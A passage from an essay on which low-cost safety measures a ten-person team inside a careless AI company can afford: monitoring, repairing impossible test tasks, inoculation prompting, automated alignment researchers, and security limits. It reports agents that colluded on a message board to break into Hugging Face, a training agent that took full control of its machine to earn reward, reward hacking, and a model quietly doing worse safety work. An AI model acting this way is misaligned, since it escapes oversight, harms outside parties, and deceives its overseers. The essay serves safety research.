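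A safety measure that seems trivial to the team that invented it can take up more staff time than the team itself works. A check that takes each of 1,000 researchers five minutes a day uses about 83 hours of staff time daily, while the whole safety team works about 80.

Shah later allowed one partial exception for monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact. He expected this to make some people's work harder, but probably not by much, especially if the team combined it with analysis the company wanted anyway. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, frontier developers already do this kind of monitoring and have people examine what the monitor flags. OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' coding agents worked this way and spread without a serious accident to force it, which suggests that Shah's exception is important. The weakness of this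 kind of monitoring is that the team learns about harm only after it has happened.

Even this measure depends on access to the transcripts. One commenter worried that a company might stop information from passing between departments, so that the ten couldn't audit risky work themselves and would have to find someone in every team to do it for them. Shah answered that information moves badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if nobody intends it, unless the company works hard to prevent this. He guessed that more staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree. OpenAI's experience fits his view, since the leaders who handled the July outage never heard about the agents' first message board.

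The same commenter described a more extreme case, in which AI does so much of the work that a handful of trusted people can run the company's most advanced project. The ten might not even know about it. A company worried about leaks could reasonably arrange things this way.

The team could also lose its people if the company comes to see them as troublemakers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, for disputed reasons, and losing three people would remove nearly a third of a ten-person team's capacity. A small team can partly protect its work by building tools that other people can run and getting those tools switched on by default, because a measure that only one person understands will probably stop when that person leaves.

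Much depends on who the ten are. One sceptic thought a very well-chosen group might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Someone who replied conceded that at least some of the ten would need a level of drive and political skill that is unusual, though not unknown, among AI safety people.

### Better instructions and solvable tasks

In its investigation of the July break-in, OpenAI identified two inexpensive changes that might have helped, one of which was to give the agents better instructions. OpenAI used short, generic instructions in its tests of hacking ability, whereas the models customers use run inside software designed for the product and get instructions that encourage them to stay within bounds.

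In the test that OpenAI built after the incident, ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI's technical report gives a similar result for Codex, where the tendency fell to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary.

That is a large effect for something the company already had. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so this result doesn't show how much a team would gain by copying the instructions alone. OpenAI also reported only the relative reduction, not how many attacks remained. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven. Seven could still have been enough, because the agents shared what they found. One agent discovered 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted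 them for all the others. But seven agents would have had far fewer discoveries to share.

The other change was to find the broken tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident, according to OpenAI. These were 22% of the tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

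(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task. The test told them to break into a program through a particular weakness, and that weakness didn't actually allow it. The people who built ExploitGym hadn't meant to include such tasks.

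Finding the tasks that might be impossible would have taken almost no effort, because the list was in OpenAI's own test results. Checking them would take longer. If an expert needed two hours for each task, all 198 would take 396 hours, or about a week for a team of ten. Some of the tasks would just be difficult, and the company would want to keep those, since they show when a new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't. The experts would also make mistakes, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. For the doubtful cases, the team could tell agents that a task may be impossible and give them a way to report it.

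Nobody knows whether removing impossible tasks would have prevented the break-in. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, so limiting their effort might have helped too, though the tests would then have measured less of what the models could do. Unlike most safety measures, removing impossible tasks also benefits the people who run the tests, because these tasks waste compute and make the scores harder to interpret.

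Training is much harder to clean up than a single test. On May 8, four days before the first message between agents, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried and failed to get onto the internet through the company's software service. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward.

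OpenAI tries to repair tasks like these, but technical faults, subtle configuration mistakes and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments during a month-long freeze in April, which gives an idea of the work involved. Ten people could check a test with 898 tasks by hand. To check training tasks, they would probably have to build a tool that picks out suspicious ones, then persuade their owners to fix them.

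### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A company may also know that its training examples are flawed but be unable to afford better ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed changing the instructions in the examples but not the answers. The project included researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and two training programmes for safety researchers.

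Suppose a set of coding examples is full of cheats, programs that pass the one test the user can see and fail on any other input. The team adds a sentence asking for such a program to every training request, then trains the model on the same answers as before. People who use the finished model make requests without the extra sentence. Wichers and colleagues think this works because the model learns to cheat only when asked.

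The researchers tested the method on four bad habits: cheating on coding tasks, judging restaurant reviews by a misleading clue, agreeing with a user's wrong answers in mathematics, and writing abusive replies. With suitable wording, it reduced all four while the model kept most of the useful skills it was supposed to learn. In one coding experiment, where every training example was a cheat, the model still wrote correct programs more often after training than before with two of the four wordings, probably because the examples also taught it to follow instructions and write proper code.

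The method adds a sentence to each example in a training run that the company was going to do anyway. Most of the work is finding the right sentence. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked in the mathematics experiment, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The team can narrow the choice by trying each sentence on the model before training, because the sentences that produce the most bad behaviour at that stage tend to work best in training. In four of the five cases where Wichers and colleagues checked this, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the sentences at all before training, so the check couldn't rank them.

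These experiments used fairly small models that learned by imitating examples. Wichers and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work. OpenAI's research model was rewarded for cheating during this kind of training.

Later studies also found that the bad behaviour may still be there in cases of emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave much more generally. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight training runs in which GPT-4.1 learned from examples of insecure code, each with the added instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models could still give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, even under some harmless instructions.

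*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) identifies a similar risk: the original sentence, or a paraphrase of it, can bring the bad behaviour back. One remedy tested there is to train the model further to give its normal answers when the sentence is present. A team that needs this has to do a second training run and test the model under many different instructions, so the method costs more than it first appeared to. If the team tests only ordinary requests, it may not notice that the behaviour is still there.

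### Automated researchers

A team that is short of people can now have AI do some of its research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure at the same time. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive a score. The agents could see each other's results, and they continued until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours.

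The score for each safety test was the share of the remaining gap that the new model had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues then combined the tests with a geometric mean, which sharply lowers a method's overall score if it does badly on any test. If a method closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another, the ordinary average would be 34% but the geometric mean only 16%. They also threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

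For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved the model on another test that the agents had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

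The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because the scores were noisy, the top one partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid the researchers. Five agents working for the full 48 hours each would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. These figures leave out GPU costs, which don't add much because training all 1,601 methods in the study took only about 800 GPU-hours. A team with 0.3% of OpenAI's 2025 computing power could have done that training in about ten minutes if it had spread the work perfectly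 across its GPUs.

It also leaves out the people who chose and checked the tests, whose work was essential. When agents had only one test to improve on, the results didn't carry over to others. Agents also can't fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure. OpenAI built its test for attacks on outside infrastructure after the break-in, so automated researchers in June would have had no such test to improve on. The half-hour training runs are also a limit, because some failures appear only when an agent works for days.

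One experiment came closer to a frontier developer's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 approaches. The best used about 2,400 examples, while published training methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. It brought the model to 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This comparison favors Sonnet 5, though, because it was trying to raise the model's score on that audit. The experiment also covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such gains persist after a lot of further reinforcement learning.

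Someone also has to check that the agents work honestly. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. A team using its own company's model may have a different problem, since GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research. The team would need to make sure that the model had really tried a failed idea before giving up on it.

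### The costs that a compute budget leaves out

A measure that uses almost no compute can still take a lot of staff time. Suppose the ten run a monitor on a million transcripts a day and it wrongly flags one in 10,000. Even that low rate produces 100 false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to check, that is 25 hours of work a day, so three of the ten do almost nothing else. The team would also need cover at night and at weekends, because incidents can happen then too, as when the agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday.

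Delaying a training run can cost more than the safety measure that causes the delay. Suppose a safety check runs on a single chip but holds up a training run on 10,000 chips for six hours. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, the check adds $12 to the team's own budget, but the delay costs $120,000. The head of the training run would notice the larger cost, and would be right to ask whether the check could run alongside the training.

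Measures that look similar can differ a lot once all the work they involve is counted. Better instructions for a test take a few days to write and try out, and then take up nobody's time. A review of impossible tasks takes a week or two but saves other people work later. A monitor is never finished, because each new product or training method can produce new kinds of false alarm. The ten might do better to complete two or three measures that then need little attention than to start a monitor that occupies them permanently, unless they can get another team to answer its alerts.

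One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* suggested looking for safety measures that also improve the product, for instance by catching attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Such measures can benefit people outside the team instead of only adding compliance overhead. But this approach limits what the team can work on, since some dangerous behaviour doesn't bother customers.

### Work that people outside can do

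Shlegeris expected that, during the most dangerous period, far more people who worried about catastrophe would be outside the careless company than inside it. Those outside can help the ten inside by producing exportable research. If one careless company is well ahead, he thought, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can use over reducing the risks from their own models. If several companies are about level, staff at a careless one should concentrate on preventing a disaster there and leave research for general use to people elsewhere.

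This makes good use of the insiders' access. Many people can invent a training method, but only employees can try it on the company's unreleased model or find out which team's software has no monitor.

Wichers et al. and Chen et al. both published their code, so an engineer at another company can start from a working program, but the experiments still have to be repeated on that company's own models. A sentence that works as an inoculation for a small open model may fail on a larger one because so much depends on a single word, but the procedure for choosing a sentence should still be useful. Similarly, the training recipes that the automated researchers found may matter less than the system that found them. Sonnet 5 searched for new training data for the early version of Opus 4.8 rather than just copying a recipe from the smaller models.

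Outsiders can also analyse what a company's models have done, but this takes more of the insiders' time. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the July break-in, OpenAI's staff had to answer their questions and assemble new sets of transcripts during an unusually busy period. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free model access on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. A company that ignored misalignment would be unlikely to pay for that or let outsiders see the transcripts, so the help the ten can count on is mostly research that needs no access, such as new tests, open tools and experiments on open models.

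### What ten people can't buy

Strong security is beyond a team of this size. Ten people can point out a weakness in a shared service, but they can't rebuild the systems that everyone else depends on. OpenAI wrote that its work after the break-in took "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, 15 times as many people as Shlegeris's whole team.

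Weak security can also undo cheaper measures. A reader of Shlegeris's 2026 essay for Redwood Research liked the idea of inexpensive safeguards that companies could easily adopt, but worried that models with better hacking skills would remove many of the gains, since the safeguards are software that a model might attack. The worry is realistic, because OpenAI's agents took over a server that the company used to control their access to software.

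The ten can't stop training either, because a halt interrupts the work of hundreds of people. OpenAI's halts in the summer and in September each followed an incident that its executives couldn't ignore, and the company didn't promise clearer rules on who can stop a run until after the break-in. A small team can make a future halt easier by finding out in advance which systems to switch off and who is allowed to do it.

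The ten would also have no authority over a launch. Even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only recommend a delay. A small team can make sure a test for a dangerous behaviour exists and its results reach the people who decide. If those people don't respond, the team can go outside the company, and one commenter suggested that whistleblowing would work well alongside concrete evidence of danger. But a warning doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers couldn't determine whether it was safe.
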